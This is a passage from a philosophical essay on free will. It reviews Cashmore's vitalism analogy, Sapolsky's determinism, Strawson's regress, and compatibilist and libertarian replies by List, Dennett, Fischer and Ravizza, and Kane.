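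At the end of the paper, Cashmore notes that biologists often state proudly in textbooks that living things obey the laws of chemistry and physics, and contrast this with the old belief in vital forces. He finds it ironic that the same biologists believe in free will, which he calls "nothing less than a continuing belief in vitalism". He also worries that this belief holds back research on the molecular basis of behaviour. Francis Crick, one of his allies, had ridiculed vitalists in 1966. In an interview shortly before his death, Crick agreed that his scientific decisions had resulted from deterministic processes and that the feeling of will is an illusion.

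Cashmore moves rather quickly from Descartes to vitalism, and MercatorNet's *Free will and fruit flies* objects that he treats dualism and vitalism as the same thing. A soul that changes what the body does would resemble a vital force in one important way, since both break causal closure. But Descartes thought that animals were machines, and he explained the heartbeat and digestion without any vital force. A person can also believe in only one of the two, free will or vital forces, as Helmholtz and Cournot did.

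### What Cashmore would change in court

In English and American law, a person is usually guilty of a serious crime only if they had a guilty mind, and courts excuse some defendants as insane. Cashmore thinks that judges and juries draw this line arbitrarily. Jeffrey Dahmer murdered seventeen young men and did grotesque things to their bodies, but his insanity defence failed. It failed, according to Cashmore, because Dahmer had lied to the police, which showed that he knew he was doing wrong. Cashmore objects that the law also assumes Dahmer could have acted on this knowledge. He quotes the psychiatrist Abraham Halpern, who saw no moral basis for excusing people because of mental disease but not because of heredity or poverty.

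Cashmore would have the jury decide only whether the defendant committed the act, regardless of state of mind, and psychiatrists would not testify at that stage. A court-appointed panel of experts would then advise on punishment and treatment. Prisons would remain, to protect the public, protect offenders from the public, provide psychiatric help, deter crime and ease the pain of victims.

These proposals go further than Cashmore's argument supports. One driver runs over a pedestrian on purpose, and another does so because the brakes fail. Genes, environment and chance produce both events, but only the first driver is likely to try it again, so even a court concerned only with public safety would want to know what each driver intended. Cashmore has argued that people's intentions are not free, not that people have no intentions. The experts could consider intention later, but only after the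 jury had convicted both drivers.

Some supporters of reform still find the proposals useful. Freethought Blogs' *On free will* (2023) calls them detailed and careful, and presents them alongside the philosopher Gregg Caruso's view that deterrence and rehabilitation can justify punishment but desert never can.

### Two letters and an endorsement

The journal published two critical letters in 2010, each with a reply from Cashmore. James McEvoy, a chemist, stated his objection in his title, *A justice system that denies free will is not based on justice*. Cashmore answered in *Reply to McEvoy* that the present system is based on a false understanding of biology. The two claims are compatible, because if justice means giving people what they deserve, and nobody deserves anything, then neither the present system nor Cashmore's would be just.

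Henrik Anckarsäter, a forensic psychiatrist in Gothenburg, wrote the other letter, *Has biology disproved free will and moral responsibility?* He accepts that genetic differences account for at least half of the differences between people in their liability to commit crimes. This figure describes variation across a population, and doesn't mean that genes cause half of all crimes or half of any one crime. Researchers attribute the rest of the variation to the environment by default, but Anckarsäter points out that they cannot distinguish environmental effects from randomness or uncaused free choice. He concludes that until somebody explains all the variation or demonstrates a sufficient cause of a crime, scientists have shown only that human freedom has limits.

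He is right about the statistics, but a gap in the explanation is weak evidence for uncaused choices, as Driesch's similar argument about embryos shows. Cashmore titled his reply *A belief in free will is based on faith*.

Anckarsäter's other objection, which is more troubling for Cashmore, is that Sweden had already tried something similar. Its first professor of forensic psychiatry, Olof Kinberg, dismissed accountability as "transcendental rubbish", and legislators eventually dropped the notion and made psychiatric treatment a form of sanction. Anckarsäter says this had legal and ethical drawbacks that legislators are still trying to sort out, and that it grew from the same roots as Sweden's notorious sterilisation campaigns. The Swedish experience suggests that a court which stops asking what offenders deserve may also lose a reason to limit what it does to them, though it doesn't show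 that people have free will.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne thought that Cashmore made the better case in both exchanges. In *Biology and free will* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he says he had avoided the subject for years, disbelieving in free will but acting as if he had it, until Cashmore's paper made him return to it. He adopts Cashmore's definition and says that anyone who still believes in free will is tacitly accepting "a species of vitalism". He thinks a consistent scientist can't believe in free will any more than in a theistic God. In Quillette's *Why We Shouldn't Bet on Having Free Will* (2019), he again compares a will that overrides the laws of physics to a god for whom there is no evidence. He still calls himself a determinist in *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025).

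Coyne has not kept to the definition, however. Rationally Speaking (2012), the blog of the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, quotes him proposing a different test: you have free will if you could have chosen differently when the tape of your life was rewound to the moment of a decision, with every molecule in the same place. This is very close to the definition that Cashmore had rejected, because a single random event in the brain might change the choice on the second run. Pigliucci objects that nobody can ever rewind the tape, so people who call free will an illusion on these grounds are not relying on science. He is partly right. Scientists have good evidence that decisions involve only physical causes, but no experiment can show whether physical causes are enough for free will.

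Another blogger, RJS, argues in *Is Free Will Anti-Science?* that if Cashmore is right, he is also irrelevant, because nobody is free to choose how to run the courts. This confuses determinism with fatalism. If a legislator reads Cashmore's paper and votes for reform because of it, the paper has made a difference, even if the legislator could not have done otherwise.

### Sapolsky's *Determined*

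Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, published the fullest version of the case in 2023 in *Determined*. He starts with an act, such as pulling a trigger, and asks why it happened. Part of the answer is what certain neurons did a second earlier. But those neurons were affected by the person's hormones that morning, stress or trauma in recent years, how the frontal cortex matured in adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes, and the culture the person's ancestors created. No single science explains the act, but Sapolsky argues that the sciences together leave no gap for free will. He challenges believers to find a neuron, or a whole brain, that produces behaviour independently of this history.

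He wants to know where the intentions of Libet's participants came from, a question that remains even if they were fully conscious of them. He is not very interested in whether they decided before they knew it. He also rejects the common idea that people don't choose their talents but do choose how hard they work, since self-discipline depends on the frontal cortex, which has a history like any other part of the brain. Much of the book deals with supposed scientific grounds for free will. He argues that chaotic systems are unpredictable but still deterministic, and that complex behaviour can emerge from simple parts without changing how the parts work. In his view, quantum events are too small to matter much in the brain, and if they did matter they would make people erratic rather than free.

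Sapolsky's historical examples are mostly about blame. People once thought epilepsy came from demons, and psychiatrists once told mothers that their coldness had caused their children's schizophrenia. Biologists and doctors showed otherwise, the blame stopped, and society did not fall apart. Quillette (2017) describes an example from Sapolsky's earlier book *Behave*. Witch-hunters took a woman's failure to weep as evidence against her, until the physician Johann Weyer pointed out in the 1560s that many old women cannot cry because their tear glands have withered. In a law review article, Alces and Sapolsky use Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon*, in which people are punished for being ill. They ask why blaming wrongdoers makes any more sense than blaming the sick, if crime and disease both have mechanical causes.

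Epilepsy is a better precedent than vital force for what Sapolsky wants to abolish. Doctors still believed epilepsy was real after they stopped blaming people for it, and Sapolsky likewise accepts that people make decisions but denies that they deserve praise or blame for them. But people stopped blaming epileptics because a seizure happens whatever the person wants or thinks. A thief usually takes money because he wants it, and might not have taken it if a policeman had been watching. To extend the precedent to theft, Sapolsky has to show that this difference doesn't affect what people deserve, which he can't do from the history of epilepsy.

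### The argument in premises

The case that Cashmore and Coyne make contains two arguments, one deductive and one historical. The deductive argument is short:

1. Genes, environment and chance, working through ordinary physics and chemistry, account for everything a person does.
2. Free will, by definition, would be a component of behaviour beyond genes, environment and chance.
3. Therefore nobody has free will.

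The historical argument is a forecast:

4. Scientists once used special agents, such as the vital force, to explain what living things do.
5. These agents disappeared from science as mechanistic explanations improved.
6. Free will is a special agent of the same kind, and explanations of decisions are improving.
7. Therefore free will is likely to disappear from science too.

The deductive argument is valid, and its first premise is probably true if "environment" is defined broadly enough. A pianist who has practised for ten years has changed her own brain, and Cashmore has to count the practice as an effect of her genes, her surroundings and chance. This is reasonable, but it means that his list of causes includes a person's own efforts and deliberation. Brembs (2010), a neurobiologist who thinks the metaphysical idea of free will has almost no support, similarly warns that the failure of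 dualism doesn't automatically make actions the direct result of genes and environment plus some randomness.

Cashmore's argument therefore depends mostly on his definition of free will. The same form of argument would prove that nothing is alive, if someone defined life as a component of organisms beyond their chemistry. Biologists rejected that idea of life instead, and compatibilists reject Cashmore's definition of free will for the same reason. He might answer that most people define free will as he does, as Greene and Cohen also believed, but biology cannot establish a claim about what people believe.

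The historical argument depends on which past cases one counts. Scientists gave up vital force, phlogiston and the demons that supposedly caused epilepsy, but they kept temperature, metabolism, life and the gene after explaining them. Geneticists were using the gene to explain heredity long before anybody knew what genes were made of. Someone who counts only the abandoned ideas will expect free will to disappear, and someone who counts only the surviving ones will expect a mechanism for it. Cashmore expects consciousness to survive because he thinks it very likely emerges from networks of neurons. Greene and Cohen's examples differ from both groups, because the central position of the Earth was not an agent that explained anything.

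Which group free will belongs to depends on whether it is supposed to be something beyond the physical causes of behaviour. Cashmore's definition was meant to settle that question, so the history gives his conclusion no independent support. The history does support his first premise, since physiologists found no special forces in living bodies. But compatibilists already accept that premise, and so do libertarians who rely only on chance events in the brain.

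### An argument that needs no experiment

The British philosopher Galen Strawson has argued since the 1980s that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do, whether or not determinism is true. By ultimate responsibility he means the kind that could make it just to reward some people in heaven and torment others in hell, a notion close to basic desert.

Suppose that Ted takes his flatmate's beer because he cares more about his thirst than about his flatmate. Strawson claims that to be ultimately responsible for taking the beer, Ted must be ultimately responsible for how he is, mentally speaking, at least in the respects that led him to take it. Perhaps he is, because at seventeen he decided to put himself first. But he made that decision because of how he was at seventeen, so he must be responsible for that too. If an earlier choice made him that way, the same question arises about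 that choice. Ted would have to have made infinitely many choices, each about the character that produced the next one, which he cannot have done in a finite life. If the series instead begins with a character he did not choose, he is not ultimately responsible for anything that follows from it.

Chance doesn't help, for the reason that Cashmore gave.

The weakest point in Strawson's argument is the claim that people must be responsible for their characters before they can be responsible for their acts. Many compatibilists think this requirement is too strong, and some libertarians think the chain of responsibility can begin with an undetermined choice for which the person is responsible. But the argument doesn't depend on any claim about neurons, or even about physics.

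Cashmore's opening argument, that people are not responsible for their genes or environment, is a less careful version of the same idea, and so is the story of Mr Puppet. Neither depends on recent discoveries. Cashmore quotes notes by Charles Darwin, who concluded that "one deserves no credit for anything" and should not blame others. Greene and Cohen say they expect neuroscience to give people a new appreciation of old arguments, not crucial new facts. The philosopher Adina Roskies agrees that the problem is old, but in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility* (2006) she argues that worries about responsibility which seem to come from neuroscience are misplaced, partly because common-sense ideas of freedom faced the same difficulties without it.

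Scientists needed experiments to rule out vital force, but if Strawson is right, they did not need any to rule out this kind of free will. Entelechy could have existed, so embryologists had to study embryos to find out that they develop without it. If scientists discovered an immaterial soul moving atoms in the pineal gland, Cashmore would have to accept that people have free will, and he does say that the idea makes "logical sense" for anyone who believes in the "causal magic" of religion. But Strawson would ask how the soul came to have its character. If it didn't choose its character, it is no more responsible than a brain would be, and if it did, it must already have had a character to choose with. On this argument, no discovery about souls or brains could make anyone ultimately responsible.

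## The compatibilist reply, 1962–2026

Cashmore compares free will to the vital force, but compatibilists think the immaterial soul corresponds to the vital force and free will corresponds to life. Biologists found out how organisms feed, grow and reproduce, and stopped believing in the vital force, but they still call organisms alive. In the same way, people can stop believing in the soul, learn how a brain weighs reasons and controls a body, and still say that they sometimes act freely.

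List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no "extra ingredient". Cashmore would agree with this description. He and Dennett disagree only about whether anything in the assemblage should be called free will.

So far this is just an analogy. Biologists could keep the word "life" because it still applied to processes such as metabolism and heredity. To keep "free will", compatibilists need to say what it consists of, and they have given several answers.

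### Resentment and determinism

P. F. Strawson thought that people could hold one another responsible without first settling whether determinism is true. In his British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he said that he was among those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is.

Strawson wanted to reconcile two camps. The "optimists" thought determinism harmless, because blame and punishment help regulate behaviour whether or not determinism is true. The "pessimists" replied that blame is justified only if people really deserve it, which they can't if determinism is true. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but he looked for it in ordinary feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which he called reactive attitudes.

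If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of malice or contempt, but you will normally resent it much less. Strawson pointed out that people give up resentment for two kinds of reason. One is an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", which shows that the injury did not express ill will. The person remains someone you could resent on another occasion. The other is an exemption, such as "he's only a child" or "his mind has been systematically perverted". With an exemption, you stop seeing the person as someone to resent, and may think instead about how to treat, train or manage him.

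Determinism provides neither, because it doesn't imply that everyone is always ignorant or pushed, and it can't imply that everyone is abnormal. Ted's flatmate would probably forgive him for taking the last beer if Ted had mistaken it for his own. If the flatmate learns instead that the state of the world in 1900 made the theft inevitable, he has learned nothing about whether Ted cared whose beer it was.

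Strawson also thought that people could not give up these attitudes for theoretical reasons. McKenna and Russell quote a later book in which he wrote that the disposition to have them is "naturally secured against arguments" that it is unjustified. This is less convincing, because people are also naturally inclined to favour their own group, and that doesn't make favouritism fair.

Galen Strawson could accept that determinism is not an ordinary excuse and still ask why ordinary excuses work. If they work because the person lacked control, then perhaps everyone lacks control at a deeper level, since nobody chose their own character. His father, P. F. Strawson, held that excuses work because they show the person bore no ill will. This explains the ordinary cases equally well without leading to a regress, but it does not prove that anyone deserves, in the basic sense, to suffer.

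The account also shows a difference from vitalism. Driesch introduced entelechy as a hypothesis about what moves cells around. The flatmate's resentment depends on beliefs, such as the belief that Ted knew whose beer it was, but not on a hypothesis about how Ted's neurons work.

### Control that responds to reasons

People whom Strawson would exempt, such as small children, seem to lack an ability that most adults have. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (2012) try to define this ability, which they call guidance control, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998. A person has it when an action comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. They use "mechanism" to mean whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. The test for responding to reasons is whether the person would act differently if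 the reasons changed but the process stayed the same.

Suppose a shop assistant takes £20 from the till. She would have left it if she had noticed a camera or known that the money was for a colleague's funeral, so she passes the test. Another assistant has a compulsion to steal. He would take the money even if a policeman were watching, or if he knew that he would lose his job and his home. He understands these reasons, but they make no difference to what he does, so he fails.

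Fischer and Ravizza began with a weaker test, which a person passes if even one possible reason would lead him to act otherwise. A thief who would ignore the policeman but leave the money if the notes had been printed on a Tuesday passes this test, though he hardly seems to be in control. They therefore ask for "moderate" responsiveness. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, including some moral reasons, and must be able to act on at least some of them. For example, someone who sees a £100 fine as a reason not to steal should see a £1,000 fine as a better one. A generally sensible person who cannot recognise one particular reason still passes the revised test, though it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring that reason.

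These tests concern what people would do if their reasons were different, so the results are the same whether or not determinism is true. On this account, people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a surgeon has secretly put a device in the first assistant's brain that would make her steal if she began to hesitate. She doesn't hesitate, and the device does nothing. She could not have left the money, but she is responsible because she took it through her own deliberation, which responds to reasons. If the device had intervened, the mechanism that produced the theft would not have been her own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced cases like this in 1969.

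A neuroscientist who explained the assistant's deliberation would be explaining how the assistant responds to reasons. Biologists have explained how bacteria respond to milk sugar, and nobody concluded that the bacteria do not really respond to it.

### Self-control that evolved

Dennett added a history of how such abilities arose. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he argued that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable, because even a deterministic world can contain creatures that avoid things. An animal that sees a rock coming and ducks has avoided an injury. More complex animals can foresee more and so avoid more. Human beings can also discuss their reasons, make plans and anticipate their own weaknesses. On this view, free will developed by degrees, and there need not have been a first creature that had it.

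In Prospect's *Are we free?* (2014), Dennett discusses experiments on obedience in which many people gave in to pressure to do things they should have refused to do, while a few resisted. Dennett thinks other people can learn to notice and resist this kind of pressure too. If he is right, scientific knowledge about what causes people's behaviour can give them more control over it.

He also complains about what he calls "rathering", in which writers say that a person is a bulge in the threads of causation *rather than* an autonomous chooser, without explaining why someone can't be both.

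Ducking saved the animal from an injury, but an incompatibilist will point out that if determinism is true, the animal could not have stayed still. So Dennett has shown that foresight and self-control can exist in a deterministic world, which is important, but he has not shown that anyone in such a world could have acted differently given exactly the same past.

Dennett sometimes denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when told to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett argued that Luther was taking responsibility for what he did. Christian List, who has borrowed a good deal from Dennett, thinks instead that Luther could have recanted, but not without betraying his convictions.

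### Why options feel open

Computer scientists trying to make machines plan ahead found a possible explanation of why people feel that several options are open to them. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) suggested that a deterministic process can make choices using a non-deterministic theory of what the agent might do. He thought people have the sensation of free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their choices.

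Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, develops a similar idea. A planning program has to start from some actions that it labels as reachable. It works out what each would lead to, labels those results as reachable too, and picks the best result. For example, if you can throw a rock, and throwing it would break a window, then you can break the window.

Suppose Ted's brain compares taking his flatmate's beer, staying on the sofa, and buying a beer at the shop. Drinking a beer has a value of 5 to him, annoying his flatmate −6, and walking to the shop −3. Taking the flatmate's beer therefore scores 5 − 6 = −1, staying on the sofa scores 0, and buying a beer scores 5 − 3 = 2, so Ted goes to the shop. With those values, the calculation could not have had a different result. But Ted's brain still had to treat all three actions as reachable in order to compare them. It couldn't have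 labelled two of them impossible at the start, because identifying those two required the result of the calculation.

Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that only one action is possible, which seems to contradict their feeling that they can choose. His essay *The Ultimate Source* attributes the feeling of freedom to the mind's labeling of options as possible, together with people not yet knowing what they will decide. His general method, described in *Dissolving the Question*, is to explain why a question seems puzzling instead of arguing for one of the answers.

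This account of the feeling is plausible, but it is based on how a planner would have to work, not on experiments with people. A sceptic could accept it and still call the feeling an illusion. The compatibilist has to add that the search controls what Ted does. If annoying his flatmate had lowered the score for taking the beer by only 1, that score would have been 4 and he would have taken it.

The labels can also be wrong, so feeling that an option is open doesn't prove that it is. An agoraphobic may plan a walk in the park and then find that he can't open the front door.

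### Open for the agent, fixed in physics

Fischer and Ravizza do not require the ability to do otherwise, and Yudkowsky takes that ability to mean that a person would do otherwise if they chose to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) thinks that both approaches concede too much. He agrees with libertarians that free will requires more than one action to be really possible, but argues that this can be true even if physics is deterministic.

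His argument depends on the fact that one psychological state can correspond to many physical states. Ted could be thirsty and undecided with slightly different patterns of activity in his neurons. Here are two physical histories, with *p* and *q* standing for exact physical states of Ted and everything around him:

| Time | Physical history 1 | Physical history 2 | What Ted is doing or thinking |
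|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p*₁ | *q*₁ | In both, he is thirsty and notices the beer |
| 2 | *p*₂ | *q*₂ | In both, he weighs his thirst against his flatmate's annoyance |
| 3 | *p*₃ | *q*₃ | In 1 he takes the beer; in 2 he leaves it |

List defines determinism as the condition that any two possible histories that are the same up to some time are the same at all times. The two physical histories satisfy this definition because they differ from the beginning, and each physical state leads to only one successor. Anyone who knew that Ted was in *p*₁ could in principle work out that he would take the beer.

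In the last column, the two psychological histories are the same at times 1 and 2 but differ at time 3, so determinism is false at the psychological level. Ted's psychological state at time 2 is consistent with both taking the beer and leaving it. List concludes that both actions are possible for Ted, although only one continuation of the physical history is possible.

This result is mathematically sound, but it is harder to say why what is possible for Ted should depend on the psychological description. List answers that people cannot explain human behaviour without that description. List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to go to King's Cross. Both journeys succeed because each driver understood the request and had a reason to comply. Describing what the two events have in common in terms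 of particles would be practically impossible. Economists and psychologists also assume that people have several options, and adding an option that nobody takes can change their predictions.

However, a coin seems to have the same sort of openness. The description "a coin is spinning in the air" is consistent with both heads and tails, even though the coin's exact speed and angle may settle how it will land. Perhaps Ted's options are open only in this sense, because a psychological description leaves out the details that determine what he will do.

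List can explain why a coin has no free will, because he also requires that an agent have goals and that its intentions control what it does, and a coin has neither. He makes three points to show that the openness is not mere ignorance. First, unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics but is real, and he thinks options are real for the same reason, which is that the best explanations at their own level need them. Second, he argues that critics who say the exact physical state fixes Ted's action are only repeating that physics is deterministic, which nobody had denied and which doesn't show that Ted's psychological state fixes his action. Third, there might be no most basic level of description. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could consistently have endless levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic. In such a world it would make no sense to ask whether the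 future was open without specifying a level.

These are good reasons to think that "Ted could have left it" is often a sensible thing to say. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is surely not asking about the positions of all the particles in the universe. But on any particular evening Ted's physical state is either *p*₁ or *q*₁. If it is *p*₁, he would have left the beer only if the physical world had been different all the way back. Incompatibilists think this is what matters for whether he deserves blame. List can reply that they are looking at the wrong level, but the two sides disagree about which level matters.

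Other philosophers have tried to show that the levels can't be kept apart. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to. In this model, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an imaginary "atomic slit" to argue that physical information affects what an agent can do.

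List also admits that his view could be false. If psychologists found laws under which a person's psychological state allowed only one action, he would have to conclude that people lack free will of this kind. He thinks this unlikely, because genes, upbringing and the other factors that researchers study explain only part of the variation in what people do. Such laws would be less of a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's view, since a person whose psychology was deterministic could still respond to reasons.

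### Bypassing a decision or making it

In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson use a thought experiment to ask what in a scientific explanation would actually threaten free will. They imagine a woman named Jill who wears a cap that records all her brain activity, which neuroscientists use to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it. The neuroscientists correctly predict that she will vote for Smith as president and Green as governor. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

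Compatibilists think that predicting a person's vote from her brain activity need not rule out free will. Scientists may be able to predict that Jill will vote for Smith because they can follow the brain activity that makes up her thinking about the candidates. If Smith's opponent had impressed her more, her brain activity would have been different, and so would the prediction and the vote.

In another version of the story, the neuroscientists can change Jill's decisions before she is aware of making them. If they make her vote for Green whatever she thinks of him, they have bypassed her deliberation, and her reasons make no difference. Eddy Nahmias argues that people often hear "your brain caused it" as if it described this kind of case, in which the brain caused the vote instead of the person. But if certain brain activity *is* Jill's deliberation, that activity can cause her vote without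 bypassing her. Similarly, enzymes do not bypass a cell's metabolism, because metabolism is largely what enzymes do.

The distinction also explains why epilepsy was an awkward precedent for Sapolsky's argument about blame, since a seizure, unlike most thefts, bypasses what the person wants.

List argues that Jill's reasons can cause her vote even if her neurons are already enough to cause it, because a cause is something that makes a systematic difference to its effect. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still intended to vote for Green, she would still have voted for him. Without that intention, she would not have. So her intention makes a more reliable difference to her vote than the exact pattern of firing does. This is a reasonable way to use the word "cause", and biologists and social scientists often use it this way, but philosophers who think that only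 the lowest-level physical events cause anything will not accept it.

Neuroscience could therefore threaten free will by showing that people's reasons never affect their actions and that people only make them up afterwards. This does sometimes happen. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that people can feel they caused a movement that an experimenter's accomplice had produced. Dennett objects in Prospect that being wrong in such strange circumstances doesn't show that people are always wrong. Nahmias and Thompson accept that their view depends on how a future science of the mind turns out, in particular on whether conscious thinking has a role in it.

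### Six capacities

In November 2026 the neuroscientist Paul Verschure offered a more detailed list of what free will consists of. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, argues that they evolved because animals had to deal with other animals whose intentions they could not see. With Ted as the example, the six capacities are roughly these:

- Active decoupling: Ted can imagine his flatmate's reaction before anything has happened.
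- Endogenous drive: his goals come from his own needs, such as thirst, and not only from what is in front of him.
- Leeway: he can come up with alternatives, such as going to the shop.
- Normative self-governance: he can work out what other people expect of him and hold back an impulse.
- Diachronic integrity: having promised to replace the beer, he can stick to this until tomorrow.
- Experiential ownership: he can tell what he did from what merely happened to him.

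Verschure thinks responsible agency requires all six capacities, though it comes in degrees. This may be too strict, since someone whose severe memory loss prevents them from keeping a long-term commitment may still be responsible for a deliberate insult. In a companion paper, he proposes to test the list by disabling the capacities in models.

Leeway is probably the most useful item, because accumulation models don't explain where options come from. Verschure says the same of neuroscience in general. He also criticises Fischer and Ravizza for leaving the ability to do otherwise unexplained, and Dennett for relying on random variation to generate options, which he thinks would leave the result to luck.

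In his account, the process that generates alternatives is "deterministic, history-dependent and owned by the agent". He says that compatibilism "loses its role" once there is a causal theory of agency, because compatibilists then have no conflict to resolve. By the usual definition, though, someone who believes that free will can work deterministically is a compatibilist.

Verschure also objects that compatibilists don't show how a person could be the ultimate source of an action, but he doesn't seem to show this either. Ted did not choose the needs he was born with or the history that shaped his alternatives, so Galen Strawson's regress applies to the six capacities as much as to responsiveness to reasons.

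Since the capacities are forms of control, Verschure proposes them as a checklist for artificial systems as well as animals. List takes a similar view of his own three conditions. He argues that if having only mindless parts ruled out free will in a computer, it would also rule out free will in people.

### The charge of changing the subject

Many critics think compatibilists have given the name "free will" to something else. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) discusses Fischer and Ravizza, as well as List, under the heading "Trying to preserve free will by redefining it". A reader of Pigliucci's blog compared the move to redefining God as trees. The existence of trees doesn't settle whether God exists.

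To answer this, compatibilists need an account of when to say that a thing doesn't exist and when to say that it exists but isn't what people thought. People once thought water was an element. When chemists found that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, they corrected the theory and kept the word. Chemists who decided that phlogiston didn't exist dropped the word as well.

Susan Hurley discussed two views of how words refer in *Is Responsibility Essentially Impossible?* (2000). On one view, a word refers to whatever fits the theory people associate with it, so if nothing fits, the thing does not exist. On another, a word refers to whatever is really there in the examples people apply it to, even if their theory is badly wrong. "Water" seems to work this second way, since people could point to rivers and rain. It is easier to conclude that something does not exist on the first view,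 but Hurley warned against exaggerating this difference, because the examples may turn out to have nothing important in common.

She then considered the claim that responsibility requires people to have chosen the causes of their choices, and the causes of those, all the way back. She agreed that this is impossible, but did not agree that nobody is therefore responsible. On both views, the essence of a thing should help explain something about it, as the composition of water helps explain why it boils and freezes as it does. A condition that nobody could meet cannot explain the difference between a driver who runs someone over on purpose and one whose brakes fail, so it is doubtful that this condition is the essence of responsibility.

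This is a strong but not decisive reply to anyone who concludes directly from Galen Strawson's regress that responsibility does not exist. People can care a great deal about an incoherent idea, and a sceptic may say that basic desert is such an idea.

Manuel Vargas, who calls his position revisionism, concedes more to the critics. He thinks that many people's ordinary idea of free will includes libertarian elements, which are probably false, though survey researchers disagree about how common these elements are. He argues openly that people should correct the idea rather than abandon it, so critics can't accuse him of hiding the change. In *Building Better Beings* (2013) he defends praise and blame partly because they help people get better at recognising and acting on moral considerations. If a revised idea of responsibility can support these practices, there is a reason to keep the word.

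Shaun Nichols doubts that there is always a single correct answer. *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), which he wrote with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, discusses the catoblepas, a bull-like creature in old bestiaries whose head was so heavy that it always hung down. The stories probably came from sightings of wildebeest. In some contexts it seems acceptable to say that catoblepases don't exist, because no animal fits the description, and in others that they do exist and are wildebeest. In *Bound* (2015) Nichols applies this idea to free will. On this view, "free will does not exist" and "free will is not what people thought" may both be acceptable ways to report the same facts, and people may have to choose between them for practical reasons. Racine also treats the concept as a tool and would use research on how people make voluntary choices to enrich it.

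The comparison with trees now looks unfair, because responsiveness to reasons does much of what people have always wanted from free will, while trees do hardly any of the things that God was supposed to do. Responsiveness to reasons distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and an adult who signs a contract from one who has been drugged. Nahmias and Thompson suggest solidity as a better comparison. People were surprised to hear that a table is mostly empty space, but they did not decide that solidity was an illusion.

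The comparison with solidity works well for control but less well for basic desert. A table holds up a plate just as reliably after physicists have explained its solidity, but people may lose their justification for making someone suffer once they accept that he was not the ultimate source of what he did. Vargas can defend blame by its benefits, but these do not show that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, so the sceptic can fairly say that Vargas has changed the subject on this point.

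## The libertarian reply, 1996–2026

Compatibilists can accept almost any mechanism that neuroscientists find behind decisions, as long as it responds to reasons, but a fully deterministic mechanism would rule out free will as libertarians understand it.

Libertarians look rather like vitalists, since both predict that scientists will fail to find a certain kind of explanation. But many libertarians predict only that scientists won't find a deterministic explanation of decisions, whereas the vitalist Hans Driesch predicted that they wouldn't find any mechanism that could rebuild a sea urchin from half an embryo.

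### John and the poor box

Robert Kane spent half a century developing a libertarian view of free will that posits nothing in addition to the brain. Other libertarians had appealed to something more, such as Descartes's immaterial mind or Kant's self outside space and time, to settle what physical causes left undetermined. In *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, Kane (2021) calls these "extra factors" and rejects them.

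Robert Kane thinks people can act of their own free will even when their character determines what they do, provided that undetermined choices helped to form that character. He calls such choices self-forming actions and thinks they happen when people are torn between things they want.

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane gave the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. He supposed that two efforts occur in her brain at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on, and that each interferes with the other. Which effort will succeed is undetermined, but either way she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do. Critics found it odd that anyone would try to make two incompatible choices at the same time, and Kane later dropped this part of the theory.

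The 2021 version uses a would-be thief called John, whom Kane borrows from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. John badly needs money and knows that the church is usually empty on weekday afternoons, but also that the money in its poor box goes to people who may need it more than he does. After some thought, he leans towards stealing it, but his reasons aren't decisive, so he must make an effort of will to overcome his qualms. Kane suggests that the conflict between John's motives "stirs up" indeterminism in his brain, so the effort may succeed or fail. If it succeeds, John has chosen to steal, on purpose and for his own reasons. If it fails, he hasn't chosen anything yet, and will probably go on thinking. The stronger his qualms, the more likely the effort is to fail.

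Boussinesq had also looked for places where physics leaves the outcome open, but he needed a directive principle to decide what happens there. In Kane's account, the effort is already under way in John's brain, and chance is only an obstacle to it. This is a good answer to the charge of vitalism, because the theory has no special agent for neuroscientists to eliminate. But Kane also claims that inner conflict increases indeterminism in neurons, and he cites no experiment that supports this.

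### What neuroscientists would have to find

Kane agrees that only scientists can discover whether the brain is undetermined in the way his theory needs. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who sees no evidence of quantum entanglement in the nervous system but thinks nobody can rule out that chaos amplifies tiny quantum fluctuations there. This is weak support for Kane's theory, since nobody could rule out Maxwell's undetectable influences of the soul either.

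In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) admits there are no good arguments that people have libertarian freedom. He does not think feeling free shows that they have it, because this freedom depends on a disputed claim about subatomic physics, and he thinks intuition is no better a guide to that than to the number of planets around Alpha Centauri. He makes the same objection to the argument that people must have it because they are morally responsible. But he thinks the arguments against it also fail, so the question remains open.

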